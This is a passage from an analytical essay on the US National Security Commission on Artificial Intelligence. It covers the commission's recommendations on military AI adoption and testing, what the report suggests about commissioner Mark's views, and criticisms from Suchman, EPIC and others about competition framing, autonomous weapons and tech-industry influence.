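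In September 2019 the applications group concluded that the military had some successful AI projects, but that these were small and had not changed how the services worked. Part of the problem was the Pentagon's purchasing system, which suited equipment that takes years to develop and is tested at the end, whereas software needs repeated testing and revision.

The commission thought senior leaders would have to push the change through. In March 2020 it proposed a steering committee led by top defence and intelligence officials and wanted the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report directly to the defence secretary. The final report called for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It also urged the intelligence agencies to automate many of their tasks by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial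 Intelligence issues report*.

Mark had faced a version of this problem at SRI. But SRI could start a new company to develop an invention, while the commission had to propose changes to very large existing organisations.

The commission used "justified confidence" to mean that people should rely on an AI system only as far as the evidence about its performance warrants. In 2019 the applications group suggested a minimum standard, under which a system should respond faster than a person and at least as accurately, with adequate assurance that it was safe and reliable. The March 2020 recommendations added record-keeping, so that investigators could trace a result to the data and model behind it. The final report called for better testing, more attention to how people and AI systems work together, and clear responsibility for the results.

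In 2016, Mark linked trust to machines that behave more like humans. The commission instead based confidence in a system on testing, however natural the system seemed to its users. The commission's approach is closer to the work on formal methods in Mark's division.

### What the joint report reveals about Mark's views

Mark probably supported the report as a whole, or at least found it acceptable. He stayed on the commission until it was finished, and his name appears with the other members' names. The commission also presented its work as a shared position. At the July 2020 meeting, for example, the members unanimously approved all 35 of that quarter's recommendations.

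His support for any single recommendation is less certain. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said he had abstained on some proposals, but his name is still on the final report. Members of a large commission also tend to accept proposals from colleagues who know a subject better, and a unanimous vote can include members who merely had no objection.

The overlap with his career is also weak evidence. He had led federally funded research and spoken about trust, but many AI researchers in 2021 would have supported more research money and better testing. His connection to the workforce proposals is the best documented, because he was present when the group discussed some of the ideas behind them.

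### Criticism of the commission

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, criticised the report's premises in a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute. She argued that the commission assumed American security depends on military and technological dominance, and then treated AI as necessary to maintain that dominance. If that assumption is wrong, better management of military AI does not address the main problem.

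Schmidt had explained the commission's reasoning to the House subcommittee in September 2020. He said that China was only a year or two behind in AI and would use the technology against American interests if it took the lead. "We want America to win," he said, adding that it should do so in a way compatible with American values. His argument gives a reason to compete but does not show that competition makes either country safer, which Suchman disputed.

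Before the report was finished, three groups concerned with AI risk wanted the commission to take "an expansive view" of the risks and look well beyond traditional strategic concerns. In a joint comment, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed with the commission that AI could transform national security (Future of Life Institute, 2020).

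At least one commissioner, Matheny, knew this subject well, having worked on threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The final report addressed some dangers beyond ordinary military rivalry. For example, it recommended that the United States affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Its overall framework was still competition between states, in keeping with the task Congress had set.

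EPIC welcomed the report's proposals for risk assessments and an independent auditor, but objected that the commission had not asked Congress for binding limits on the use of AI. It also criticised the commission for not supporting a ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The commission answered that nobody could reliably verify such a ban and that it doubted Russia and China would comply. This is a serious practical objection to a treaty, but the United States could still adopt its own limits.

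Another concern was the number of members from technology companies. Defense One (2021) pointed out that Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business all had someone on the 15-member commission, and questioned whose values the report represented. In reply, Horvitz mentioned his own abstentions and the commission's consultations with academics and civil society organisations, who did not have a vote.

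Members also had to disclose their interests. EPIC (2021) reported that Schmidt's ethics form was 38 pages long, about three times the usual maximum. Mark did not work for one of the large technology companies, but SRI depended heavily on federal money, and DARPA had paid for CALO. More government research spending could therefore benefit SRI, as it could many universities and laboratories. The $32 billion target was for non-defence research, though, and no known recommendation concerned a particular SRI contract. It is unclear what Mark disclosed about SRI or whether he ever abstained.
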